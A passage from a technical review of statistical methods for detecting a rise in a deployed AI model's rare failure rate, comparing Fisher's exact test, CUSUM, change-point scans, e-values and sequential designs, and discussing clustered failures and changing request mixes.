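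Ross and colleagues simulate thresholds for the highest score over all the splits, in streams that have not yet raised an alarm, so their thresholds allow for both searches. These figures are not the error rates of their scan, because they come from comparing the best split with an ordinary 5% cutoff. The simulated thresholds answer the objection well when the true failure rate is 0.5, the rate used in the simulation, because the average time to a false alarm is then correct apart from simulation error.

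For other rates, the guarantee depends on Ross and colleagues' unproved claim that 0.5 is the worst case. In their simulations with a target ARL0 of 500 and the lighter of two smoothing settings, λ = 0.3, the ARL0 was 516 at a failure rate of 0.2, 529 at 0.1, 638 at 0.05 and 1,039 at 0.01. The other setting gave similar results. A tenfold drop in the rate, from 0.5 to 0.05, lengthened the scan's ARL0 by about a quarter, whereas doubling the rate in the running example made the CUSUM's false alarms twenty times as frequent. Fisher's test therefore removes most of the scan's dependence on the unknown rate, although it does not make the scan exact.

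These results are stronger than the reason Ross and colleagues give for the worst case, which is that scores are generally highest at a rate of 0.5. A flag in an almost clean stream also scores very high, as the first flag in the running example showed. The ARL0 holds up in the simulations because such flags are rare.

That also means a stated ARL0 can be nearly meaningless. At 1 failure in 10,000, the first flag arrives after 10,000 outputs on average, and the scan cannot raise an alarm before it, so its ARL0 is at least 10,000 whatever the thresholds are. An operator who chose the published thresholds for an ARL0 of 5,000 would get at least that, but the first flag would set off an alarm in just over half of unchanged streams. A useful target has to be many times the average gap between flags. The simulations do not cover such targets for rare failures, since at their lowest rate, 0.01,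 a target of 500 observations corresponds to only five flags.

Even a proof of the worst case would establish only an ARL0, which does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true ARL0 is 50,000, the longest in Ross's software, an operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month has about a 91% chance of a false alarm within a year. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an ARL0 of about 2.3 million.

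### One promise for every baseline

Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, examines what a guarantee about false alarms can mean when the rate before the change is unknown. Earlier work usually assumed a training sample from which to estimate that rate. Mei instead assumes that the operator can specify a range of acceptable values before the change, and that the value after the change lies outside this range. A water company can specify such a range when a regulator sets a maximum level for a contaminant.

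One option is to require a minimum ARL0 for every acceptable old value. If the new value is known, this reduces to the ordinary problem with a known baseline. The old value nearest the new one is the hardest to distinguish from it. For a rising failure rate, that is the highest acceptable rate. A CUSUM tuned to that rate is exactly optimal, in the sense that no monitor with the same worst-case delay has a longer minimum ARL0. Mei proves which baseline is the worst, but Ross and colleagues don't.

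The minimum hides large differences, however. Mei simulated bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises to 0 from somewhere between −1 and −0.5. The table shows the ARL0s of monitors that all had a worst-case delay of about 20 observations.

| Old mean | CUSUM tuned to −0.5 | CUSUM tuned to −1 | Mei's monitor | Best possible at this old mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 233 | 125 | 206 | 233 |
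| −0.8 | 3,580 | 4,148 | 4,688 | 5,157 |
| −1 | 31,641 | 118,223 | 83,619 | 118,223 |

The CUSUM tuned to −0.5 has the best minimum, but if the old mean is really −1, it gives false alarms almost four times as often as necessary. Mei's monitor performs slightly worse at −0.5 but much better at −1. It runs the likelihood comparison against every acceptable old value and requires more evidence against the values that are easier to rule out. Mei proves that it is nearly optimal at every old value at once, but only asymptotically, as the permitted delay grows.

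When the new failure rate is unknown too, no monitor can have the longest ARL0 at every old rate and the shortest delay at every new one. Whether CUSUM or the Fisher scan is better therefore depends on which old rates and which rises matter most to the operator. Mei found no attractive definition of the best monitor in the literature and proposed a weaker one. Mei's general theorem requires a gap between the acceptable old rates and the new ones. An operator who can't rule out any old rate has no such gap, and Ross and colleagues designed their scan for this situation.

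Mei also uses a lemma by Lorden that connects the two false-alarm guarantees. It applies to any test whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If an operator starts a new copy of the test at each observation and stops when any copy signals, the ARL0 is at least 1/α, and the worst-case delay is no longer than the original test's average delay. A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm therefore gives a lower bound on the ARL0, but a simulated ARL0 doesn't bound that probability.

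### An exact search of a finished record

The search over dates can be exact if the operator looks at the data only once, at the end of a fixed period. In 1983 Worsley showed how to do this with two measures of the difference between the early and late counts, and in 1999 Halpern proposed using Fisher's p-value instead. *Exact change point detection with improved power in small-sample binomial sequences*, by Ellenberger, Lausen and Friede, sets out the calculation.

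It relies on the same fact as Fisher's test. Given the total number of flags, every arrangement of them is equally likely if the rate never changed, so the highest score over all the splits has a distribution that does not involve the rate. An operator can compute it without listing the arrangements. First, find the highest observed score. At each split k, only an early count above some minimum keeps the score below that value. Let G_k(v) be the probability that the scores at the first k splits all stay below it, given v flags in the first k outputs. Among the first k + 1 outputs, each is equally likely to hold any of the v flags, so the last of them is a flag with probability v/(k + 1). This gives

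G_(k+1)(v) = [1 − v/(k + 1)] × G_k(v) + [v/(k + 1)] × G_k(v − 1),

with G_(k+1)(v) set to zero if v is too low to keep the score at split k + 1 below the observed maximum. At the end of a record with s flags in t outputs, where there is no further split to check, the p-value is 1 − G_t(s).

In the running example, the best split had a p-value of 0.029, which rises to about 0.125 after allowing for the search over all the splits. The p-value at the known release date was 0.045. The same flags are therefore weak rather than modest evidence of a rise when the date is unknown.

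Ross and colleagues rejected thresholds that depend on the observed data because n outputs can produce 2^n different sequences of failures and clean outputs. This is not a problem for a finished record, because the calculation needs only the total number of failures, which has n + 1 possible values. It is still a problem for the live scan, where the chance of getting this far without an alarm depends on the order of the failures as well as their number. Ellenberger and colleagues also object to simulated probabilities, including those of Ross and colleagues, because other people cannot reproduce the results. This matters little for a published table of thresholds, since everyone who uses the table gets the same answer, and the unproved worst case is a more serious problem.

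The exact test can be too cautious on short records. Ellenberger and colleagues applied it to 26 boys who had foot surgery with metal pins through the skin, 20 of whom developed infections at the pins. The hospital introduced a new care procedure after the 17th patient, but the best split came before the 12th. With a likelihood ratio as the score, the exact p-value was 0.071. They used the order of infections on either side of the best split to break ties between records that score the same in Worsley's test, which lowered the p-value to 0.057. They prove that this refinement keeps the error rate within its limit and is never less powerful than Worsley's test.

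Another refinement treats the total number of flags as random instead of fixed. *An Unconditional Test for Change Point Detection in Binary Sequences* (2018) introduced this test and showed that it is at least as powerful as Worsley's at every rate. Because the rate is unknown, the operator calculates, for each possible rate, the probability of a record with a Worsley p-value no higher than the observed one, as Ellenberger (2023) explains in *Exakte Methoden zur Analyse von Changepoints in binomial-verteilten Sequenzen mit verbesserter Power*. The largest of these probabilities is the new p-value, and Ellenberger proves that it never exceeds Worsley's. To save computation, the operator can search only a confidence interval for the rate and add the interval's error probability, which can be as small as 0.00001, to the largest probability found.

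The gains in Ellenberger's calculations are largest for records of about 15 to 25 observations. An operator with 30,000 outputs can expect almost no gain. Seven flags can be arranged in so many ways among 30,000 outputs that the highest score has a nearly continuous range of values, so the false-alarm rate of Worsley's test is already close to the permitted limit. The simpler conditional test is therefore good enough for a long record of rare failures.

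### A few planned looks at a known date

When the release date is known, an operator can run Fisher's test several times and still have an exact limit on false alarms. The operator chooses the test dates in advance and divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among them. Medical researchers call this a group-sequential design. Each test's chance of a false alarm is at most its share, whatever the common failure rate is, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%.

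Two looks at 2.5% each would not have detected the rise in the running example. After 5,000 new outputs there are three new flags and two old ones, and the p-value is 0.058. After 10,000 it is 0.045. An operator who had reserved 0.3% for the first look and 4.7% for the second would have raised an alarm at the second. Giving most of the budget to the last look loses little power there, but then only a very large rise will trigger an early alarm. The operator must choose the split before seeing the results.

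Adding up the shares gives an upper limit on the false-alarm probability, which can be far above the true value. *Rejection probability of the Fisher's exact test in a sequential design* (Pasquier, 2025) shows how to calculate the true value. The calculation starts with the probability of every pair of old and new counts at the first look and removes the pairs that would trigger an alarm. It then adds the possible counts from the next batch of outputs to the remaining pairs, and repeats these steps at each look. The total probability removed is the chance of an alarm. For the plan with two looks at 2.5% and a constant rate of 1 in 10,000, this method gives a false-alarm probability of about 0.5%. The rest of the 5% goes unused because few p-values are possible when there are so few flags.

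Pasquier's method takes the failure rates as inputs, so an operator with no baseline can use it to study a plan at a range of rates but should rely on the sum of the shares for the guarantee. Another approach sets separate alarm limits for each possible total. *A two-stage Fisher exact test for multi-arm studies with binary outcome variables* (2017) does this for every number of events that the first and second stages could produce, extending a design that Jung and Sargent proposed in 2014 for trials with two groups. Because the error stays within its limit for each of these totals, it stays within that limit overall, whatever the true rate is.

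An operator who wants to check after every new flag can use the conditional MaxSPRT, a sequential likelihood-ratio test from drug-safety research. The ordinary MaxSPRT treats the old rate as known. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that replacing that rate with an estimate ignores the estimate's variability. At each new event, the conditional version uses the ratio between the new exposure so far and the total exposure in the historical record. If the rate has not changed, the unknown rate cancels from this ratio, much as it does in Fisher's test. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, the exact limits depend only on the joint distribution of these ratios. The calculation assumes that events follow a Poisson process, which is a good approximation for rare, independent flags.

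### Choosing a test

An operator who knows the release date and will look only once should use a one-sided Fisher test. The operator should write down the number of old and new outputs before seeing the flags, and not add more outputs if the p-value is 0.06. This is the simplest procedure in the comparison, and its guarantee requires neither a known baseline nor a simulation.

With a known date and several looks, the choice depends on whether the operator can keep to a schedule. If the looks are few and fixed, such as at the end of each of the first three months, Fisher tests with a shared error budget are enough. If the operator wants to check after every flag and can set a maximum length for the monitoring, the conditional MaxSPRT makes better use of the data. The two-sample e-value suits an operator who might look after a complaint, or extend the monitoring because the result is close,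 since it does not require a schedule.

When the date of the change is unknown and the operator doesn't need a live alarm, the operator can run the exact search on the whole record at each periodic review and divide the error budget as before. Four quarterly reviews at 1.25% each have at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm in a year, whatever the baseline is. If the reviews have no end date, later reviews must get smaller shares. For example, the operator could give the jth review 5% divided by j(j + 1), which is 2.5% for the first review and 0.03% for the twelfth. These shares never add up to more than 5%, but detecting a late change then takes much stronger evidence.

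The Fisher scan is most useful, but has its weakest guarantee, as a live alarm for a change at an unknown date. An operator who can accept a simulated ARL0 can use it, but should first simulate new thresholds at several plausible failure rates, for a stream as long as the real one, and keep the strictest. An operator who needs a proven limit on false alarms at every baseline should use one of the e-value monitors or the likelihood-ratio scan of Besson and colleagues, and accept slower detection.

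## How few incidents can support an alarm

Limiting false alarms is of little use if the monitor can never raise a true one. The operator in the running example sees about two failures between releases when nothing is wrong. For Fisher's test and e-values, a short calculation gives the smallest number of failures that can support an alarm.

### The minimum number of failures

Suppose a share w of the checked outputs and all n recorded failures came after an update. If the update changed nothing, each failure had a probability of about w of coming after it, so Fisher's p-value is about w^n. If equal numbers of outputs were checked before and after, w is one half. Four failures then give a p-value of 0.0625 and five give 0.031, so an operator who uses a 5% cutoff needs five. The Swedish trial of labor induction, which had six stillbirths in one group and none in a group of nearly the same size,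 had only one event more than this minimum.

The two-sample e-value of Turner and colleagues has the same minimum. Each new failure multiplies the evidence by at most 1/w, and reaches that limit only if the operator bets that the old failure rate was zero. With equal exposure, the evidence is therefore at most 2^n after n failures, which is 16 after four and 32 after five. The alarm threshold is 20, so an alarm takes at least five failures. The bet is reckless, because a single old failure would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

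A longer old record lowers the minimum number of new failures needed for an alarm. With 20,000 old outputs and 10,000 new ones, three new failures are enough (p = 0.037), and with 190,000 old outputs, one is enough (p = 0.05). But these figures assume that the old record contains no failures, which is very unlikely for a long record if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The table compares these minimums with the number needed when the old record contains the expected number of failures.

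| Old outputs, for 10,000 new ones | New failures needed if there were no old ones | New failures needed if old ones occurred at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 190,000 | 1 | 4 |

Even with enough old data to know the old rate exactly, an operator would need four new failures to support an alarm, because three or more occur 8% of the time when one is expected. If the rate has risen to 5 in 10,000, the first 10,000 new outputs contain at least four failures 73% of the time, but at least seven only 24%.

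The minimum number of failures needed for an alarm rises when an operator tracks several kinds of harm. With ten kinds and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the usual approach is to test each at 0.5%, which requires at least eight failures with equal exposure. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) describes Tarone's observation that a test cannot cause a false alarm if its smallest possible p-value is above its cutoff, so the 5% can be divided among the remaining tests. If only three of the ten harms have six or more failures in total, the operator can test those three at 1.67% each, which lowers the minimum to six failures.

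### Coarse p-values and their remedies

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, call a p-value valid if, for any cutoff, the chance of a false alarm is at most that cutoff, whatever failure rate the two sides share. Fisher's p-value is valid, but with few failures its possible values are far apart. With equal exposure and five failures in total, the three lowest are 0.031, 0.19 and 0.5, so a 5% cutoff is equivalent to a 3.1% cutoff. With four failures or fewer, the test cannot raise an alarm at the 5% cutoff. If each side has 10,000 outputs and the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.14%, far below 5%.

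*On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) notes that a test whose true error rate is below the nominal one may often miss real differences. Coarse p-values can also make a result weaker as data arrive. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, which uses a different exact test, comparing 5 successes in 9 attempts with 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496. One more attempt in the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if it succeeds and to 0.172 if it fails.

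Seldon's detector decides borderline cases at random, which uses the whole error allowance. But in one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, two researchers using this method on identical data would have a 42% chance of reaching different decisions.

The mid-p value is a simpler remedy. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of more extreme results. For the running example's seven flags, this lowers the p-value from 0.045 to 0.026. With equal exposure, it lowers the minimum number of failures that can support an alarm from five to four.

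However, a mid-p test can exceed its nominal error rate. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and failure rate, in which the error rate of a 5% mid-p test typically stayed at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of cases. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) quotes Agresti and Gottard, who consider it more sensible to have an error rate close to the nominal one than to insist that it never exceed it. In the running example, the choice makes almost no difference to the alarms. With three or fewer old failures, mid-p requires the same number of new failures as Fisher's test, so the false-alarm rate stays at about 1.7%.

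Barnard's and Boschloo's tests keep the guarantee without treating the total number of failures as fixed. Each ranks every possible pair of old and new counts by how strongly it suggests a rise. The p-value is the chance of a pair ranked at least as high as the observed one if the old and new failure rates are equal, calculated at the shared rate that makes this chance largest. Boschloo's test ranks the pairs by Fisher's p-value. Barnard's starts with the most extreme pair and repeatedly adds the one that keeps the p-value lowest. According to Fay and Hunsberger, Barnard's test was the most powerful on average in a broad comparison. Because Barnard's test is slow to compute, for more power they recommend a test of the same type that ranks pairs by Fisher's mid-p value.

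These tests help less when failures are rare, because the calculation must allow for every shared failure rate, including 50%. At such high rates the counts are large, the p-values are finely spaced, and there is little unused allowance to recover. With equal exposure, four new failures and no old ones, Boschloo's p-value is about 0.06, barely below Fisher's 0.0625. Berger and Boos avoided this problem by searching only a confidence interval for the rate, as in Ellenberger's change-point test. With a 99.9% interval, the p-value falls to about 0.04, so four failures can support an alarm and the guarantee still holds. The same method lowers the running example's p-value from 0.045 to about 0.03.

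Needing four failures instead of five is a useful gain when failures arrive once a month. But the operator has to choose the test before seeing the counts, and these p-values are valid only if the operator tests the data once. An alarm also needs a cutoff, so the operator can't follow Yates, who argued that people should report the p-value itself and not worry about how much of a fixed 5% false-positive allowance a test uses. His advice is reasonable for a research paper.

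### When the first failure triggers the Fisher scan

The live scan uses thresholds that Ross and colleagues simulated at a failure rate of 0.5. At lower rates these thresholds are conservative, meaning that false alarms are rarer than planned. With λ = 0.1 and a target ARL0 of 500, the simulated ARL0 was 589 at a failure rate of 0.1 and 971 at 0.01. It is misleading to call the thresholds conservative for serious AI failures, which are much rarer still.

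Consider a stream of t − 1 clean outputs followed by a failure at output t. If the scan splits the stream after output k, the p-value is the late group's share of the outputs, (t − k)/t. The score is therefore

F_k = k/t,

which climbs steadily to 1 − 1/t at the last split. The smoothed score lags slightly behind, and its highest value is about

1 − 1/(λt).

With λ = 0.1, the statistic is 0.95 for a first failure at output 200 and 0.99 for one at output 1,000. The published threshold for an ARL0 of 500 is about 0.973 at output 370 and never rises above 0.977, so any first failure after about output 370 raises an alarm. At a constant failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this causes a false alarm in 96% of streams.

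The scan still meets its guaranteed ARL0 of at least 500, because the first failure takes 10,000 outputs on average to occur. Judged by ARL0, the scan looks about twenty times more cautious than required, even though almost every first failure triggers a false alarm.

Restarting the monitor does not help. The new record begins with the failure that caused the alarm, so the next failure is the second in the record. When the mth failure arrives at output t after a long clean stretch, the highest smoothed score is about 1 − m/(λt). The second failure therefore raises an alarm if it comes after about output 830 of the new record. The chance of that is 92%. The operator would get an alarm for nearly every failure, which is information already in the log.

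### Budgeting false alarms per incident

An operator can avoid this trap by deciding how many failures there should be, on average, for each false alarm. Dividing that number by the baseline rate gives the ARL0:

ARL0 = failures per false alarm / θ0.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, allowing one false alarm per 50 failures means setting the ARL0 to 500,000 outputs, or a little over four years at 10,000 checks a month. The longest setting in Ross's software is 50,000 outputs, which would contain only five failures on average.

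But the formula needs the baseline rate, which is unknown. Across the rates compatible with the operator's 2 flags in 20,000 outputs, an ARL0 of 500,000 outputs could correspond to anywhere from 6 to 180 failures, so it is better to express the ARL0 in failures from the start.

Drug-safety researchers do something similar. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) measures the length of vaccine monitoring by the number of harmful events expected if the vaccine is safe. It studies the ordinary MaxSPRT, which assumes a known baseline and can also raise an alarm at the first event. The MaxSPRT does this when the event comes unusually early, whereas the Fisher scan, which has to estimate the rate from the stream, does it when the first failure comes late. When monitoring is planned to last for 20 expected events, a first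 failure triggers the MaxSPRT only if it comes within about 1% of the usual interval between failures, or roughly the first 100 outputs at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Some vaccine monitors had informally ignored alarms based on only one or two events. Kulldorff and Silva calculated exact alarm limits that account for such a rule. Because the rule removes some false alarms, the limit for later events can be lower while the false-alarm probability stays within the 5% allowance. The table shows the effect for a monitor planned to last for 20 expected events. It converts Kulldorff and Silva's delays to outputs at a baseline of 1 failure in 10,000, averaged over the cases in which the monitor detected the rise.

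| Minimum failures for an alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Delay, doubled rate | Delay, fourfold rate | Delay, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 69,600 | 14,100 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 66,200 | 13,700 | 3,300 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 65,700 | 16,500 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 69,600 | 25,100 | 10,000 |

Requiring at least three failures before raising an alarm makes detection more likely and faster when the failure rate doubles or quadruples. When the rate rises tenfold, detection takes about 500 outputs longer. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six failures. The operator still has to monitor from the first output, since the required failures could all come early.

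A similar rule would fix the Fisher scan. The operator would ignore any split that leaves only the newest failure in the late group, drop the smoothing, and set a threshold for each successive failure instead of each output. If failures are rare and occur at a constant rate, the scores then depend only on the relative spacing of the failures. A rate ten times lower stretches the record tenfold without changing their relative spacing, so the same thresholds work at any low rate, and the operator doesn't need to assume that 0.5 is the worst case.

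The threshold for the second failure is easy to work out. If the first failure came at output T1 and the second at T2, the only remaining split with any evidence of a rise has the p-value

[(T2 − T1)/T2]^2.

If the failure rate is constant, the first failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the record up to the second. So whatever the rate is, there is a 2% chance that the gap between the two is less than 2% of that record. To allow one false alarm per 50 failures, the operator sets the cutoff at 0.02^2, or 0.0004. If the first failure came at output 10,000, the second would raise an alarm only if it came by about output 10,204. The operator can find the later thresholds by simulation. At one failure a month, this false-alarm rate gives about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm each year.

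### Data from before the change

A monitor with no baseline also needs enough data from before the change. Shekhar and Ramdas note that a change at the start of a stream is undetectable, and their bound on detection delay holds only if the uncertainty about the old rate is smaller than the change.

When the baseline is known, evidence of a rise in the failure rate keeps growing exponentially. Vovk points out that this cannot happen when the baseline is unknown, because the new rate gradually becomes "the new normal", and only the outputs from before the rise show that the rate used to be lower.

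This puts a ceiling on the evidence. Suppose A old outputs contain a failures, and the rate rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000. Vovk's rough guide to the best attainable evidence can then never exceed about

(1/5)^a × e^(4A/10,000).

With 20,000 old outputs and two failures, the ceiling on the evidence is 119. With 10,000 old outputs and one failure, it is 11, so the evidence stays below 20 however long the new version runs. For a doubling of the rate, the ceiling reaches 20 only after about 98,000 old outputs with ten failures, and collecting those outputs takes almost ten months.

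The old record also limits the chance of detection for every method that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below 5% whatever the baseline is. Such a method can raise an alarm on at most 5% of streams that had the new rate throughout, since they contain no change. A stream whose rate rose to the new rate differs from these only in its old outputs, so only those outputs can help the method tell them apart. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful possible test, then gives the highest achievable chance of detection.

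The table applies this to an operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month and compares each version only with the one before. The old version's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. "Fisher" is the chance of detecting the rise with a single Fisher test at the 5% level, run on the new version's last day. "Limit" is the highest chance any method could have of detecting it, even if the new version ran forever.

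| Months between releases | Fivefold rise: Fisher | Fivefold rise: limit | Doubling: Fisher | Doubling: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 76% | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 68% | 97% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 95% | over 99% | 22% | 46% |

Frequent updates therefore make detection harder, because they shorten both the old version's record and the time available to collect failures from the new one. With a release every two months, about DeepSeek's pace, an operator has a fair chance of detecting a fivefold rise in the failure rate, but only just before the next version replaces the one that caused it. No test can reliably detect a doubling with so little data.

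### Getting more from few incidents

Pooling the records of older versions only slightly lowers the minimum number of new failures needed for an alarm, from five to four when the old record grows from 20,000 outputs to 100,000. The same extension helps more with small rises, raising the limit on the chance of detecting a doubling from 25% to 82%. Both results assume that the older versions shared one failure rate. Including worse versions can hide a rise, and including better ones can make a harmless update look bad.

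An operator who doubts that assumption can compare versions in separate pairs and combine the results. Suppose two comparisons share no version, and each has equal exposure for both versions, three failures in the new one and none in the old. Each p-value is 0.125, and Fisher's method for combining p-values gives 0.08. The largest possible e-value for each comparison is 8, and their product of 64 raises an alarm, but only if the operator bet in advance that the old rate was zero. An operator who uses mid-p values instead would need the corrected limits that *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) derives, because a mid-p value can fall below a cutoff up to twice as often as it should. Without that correction, the combined p-value would be 0.026, which could overstate the evidence.

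Testing before release can supply a prior guess at the failure rates. Using one is safer with e-values than with CUSUM, because with e-values a wrong guess slows detection but does not weaken the false-alarm guarantee. In the stillbirth example, Turner and colleagues found that adding an estimate of the event rate from earlier research strengthened the evidence. Assuming too small a difference between the groups left less evidence than assuming nothing about its size. As long as the guarantee has to cover every baseline, a prior guess cannot remove the limits in the table. To remove them, the operator has to rule out the new rate as a possible old rate, and test prompts may be too unlike real use to justify that.

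Counting near-misses gives the test more events. Suppose a filter catches 20 harmful drafts for every harmful output that reaches users. If both rates double, a Fisher test on 20,000 old and 10,000 new outputs detects the rise in near-misses about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for serious failures alone. This assumes that the two rates move together. If the filter became less sensitive, it would catch fewer drafts and let more harmful outputs through, so the operator should monitor both near-misses and serious failures.

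The most dependable remedy is to check more outputs. With a release every two months, increasing the checks from 10,000 to 100,000 a month would raise the chance that Fisher's test detects a doubling of the failure rate from 9% to about 80%. If human review makes that too expensive, the operator can concentrate the checks on risky traffic. When 80% of failures come from a recognizable 10% of requests, checking only those requests finds eight times as many failures with the same number of checks. The rule for selecting requests has to stay the same before and after the update, and the monitor will miss a rise in failures among the other requests.

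A company that releases its own models can also keep some users on the old version for a while. It can then record failures from both versions at the same time, so the comparison no longer depends only on the few failures recorded before the release.

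## Whether failure flags behave like independent draws from one rate

The guarantees of CUSUM, the Fisher scan and most anytime-valid tests assume that, before a change, the flags are independent draws from one failure rate. Some need only exchangeability, which means that every order of a given set of failures and clean outputs is equally likely. Fisher's test relies on exchangeability directly, because its p-value is calculated by counting the possible orders. If real flags violate the assumption, exact tests lose their guarantees, as asymptotic tests do.

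*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how the methods engineers use for machines carry over to AI. It lists clustered failures, systems that keep changing and unrecorded exposure among the main obstacles, and all three affect failure flags.

### Failures that come in groups

One event can produce several failure flags. A user may retry a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, until it has worked several times. A prompt that works may also spread online, so that many users cause the same failure in the same week.

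Suppose the five later flags in the running example came from two users, one with three failures and one with two, while the two early flags came from separate users. If each user counts as one event, the test compares two events in 20,000 early outputs with two in 10,000 later ones. Fisher's p-value goes from 0.045 to 0.41, so the test no longer gives much evidence that the failure rate rose.

Clustering affects every kind of monitor. The table assumes that the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000 but failures always arrive in groups of three, so a group comes every 30,000 outputs on average. The CUSUM uses the correct baseline and the earlier limit of 3.7.

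| Monitor | Measure | Independent failures | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fisher test at 5%, after 20,000 old and 10,000 new outputs | Chance of a false alarm | 1.7% | 16% |
| CUSUM | ARL0 | 2.7 million outputs | 140,000 outputs |
| Two-sample e-value, run indefinitely | Chance of ever giving a false alarm | At most 5% | 24% |

Fisher's test fails mainly because a single group among the new outputs triggers an alarm when the old outputs contain no failures. The e-value fails because each group multiplies the evidence by 2.14 three times, or by almost 10, so two groups in a row push it past the threshold of 20. Switching from one test to the other would not help an operator whose model's failures cluster.

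Pan and colleagues show the effect in data on self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars in California must report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues took 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, and fitted a Poisson model to each company's monthly counts, with miles driven as the exposure. They then calculated the ratio of the spread of the counts to the spread that independent events would produce. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1, and failures that always came in pairs would give a ratio of 2. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

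Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. With the ordinary Poisson standard error, the trend was 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of improvement. Correcting for the extra spread reduced this to 1.3, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course is to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI survived the correction. The ratio is not enough to tell whether the counts varied so much because of clustering or for other reasons, such as the changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes that Pan and colleagues mention.

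An operator with seven flags cannot estimate such a ratio, but can count independent episodes instead, for example by grouping all failures from one account, or from near-identical prompts within a week, into one episode. The operator has to fix this rule before looking at the flags, since choosing among several groupings could produce almost any p-value. The operator should then also measure exposure in users or sessions, because a few heavy users can generate a large share of the outputs.

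Counting episodes leaves even fewer events, and with equal exposure an alarm already requires at least five. It also hides one kind of deterioration. If a circulating prompt produced harmful output one time in ten with the old version and does so every time with the new one, the number of episodes may stay the same while the number of harmful outputs rises tenfold.

### When the mix of requests changes

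The failure rate of a deployed model is an average over many kinds of request. In the earlier case, 10% of requests cause 80% of failures. Those risky requests fail 8 times in 10,000, and the others about 0.2 times in 10,000. If the risky share grows from 10% to 23%, the overall rate doubles even though the model has not changed. An alarm would correctly indicate that users now meet more failures, but restoring the old version would not help.

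*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. For the median category, the rate varied more within one release than from one release to the next, but for the categories with the largest swings, the differences between releases were bigger. Some of the variation within a release probably came from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model, but a single baseline rate still describes these data poorly.

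Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing separately for changes in inputs and in performance, which helps explain an alarm. However, the tests they list assume independent data within each period, and they discuss only predictive models, not language models.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for the mix within the chart itself. Surgeons' charts work this way, because a death after a high-risk operation is weaker evidence of bad surgery. If a request has an expected failure probability p and the operator wants to detect an R-fold rise in the odds of failure, the scores are

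log[R / (1 − p + R × p)] for a failure, and

−log(1 − p + R × p) for a clean output.

With R = 5, a failure adds about 1.6 to the score whatever the type of request. A clean response to a risky request subtracts 0.0032, about 36 times as much as a clean response to an ordinary one, and this difference accounts for almost all of the adjustment. When risky traffic grows, the score therefore falls faster between failures, which offsets the extra failures.

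A fixed alarm limit no longer gives a steady false-alarm rate when the mix of requests varies. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, recommend dynamic limits, which the operator recalculates by simulation as data arrive to keep the chance of a false alarm constant at each step. Setting p for every type of request, which the chart also requires, is harder because two failures are too few to estimate even one baseline.

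Fisher's test can adjust for the mix of request types without a baseline. The operator sorts all checked outputs, flagged or not, by request type and compares old and new outputs only within each type, so each type's unknown rate cancels out. Suppose that all seven flags in the running example came from risky requests, which made up 2,000 of the 20,000 old outputs and 2,300 of the 10,000 new ones. More than half of the outputs for risky requests are then new, so it is unsurprising that five of the seven flags are too, and the p-value is 0.29. If flags came from several types, the operator would combine the types in one exact test. This method corrects only for the types that the operator recorded.

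### A small test on customer-support data

The labels in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, revised in November 2026, came from a stream whose underlying rate changed. The data are customers' questions to two companies' support accounts on Twitter, AmazonHelp and comcastcares, and the companies' replies. A question is labeled 1 if the reply to an earlier, similar question would also have answered it.

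At comcastcares, the share of such labels rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the later test period, a fivefold rise like the one in the running example. The study's two-proportion test first signaled at the fifth of the eight later blocks (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁰). Its Page–Hinkley test, which is mathematically the same as a CUSUM, as Franck and colleagues point out, signaled at label 664 of 1,106, also in the fifth block. At AmazonHelp, neither test signaled, and the lowest p-value in any block was 0.06.

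Two streams give very little evidence about how often either monitor would work. At the 95% level, one detection in one shifted stream is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%, and one stable stream without an alarm is compatible with a false-alarm probability as high as 95%. The authors call the monitor a prototype and say they picked its thresholds once, without further tuning.

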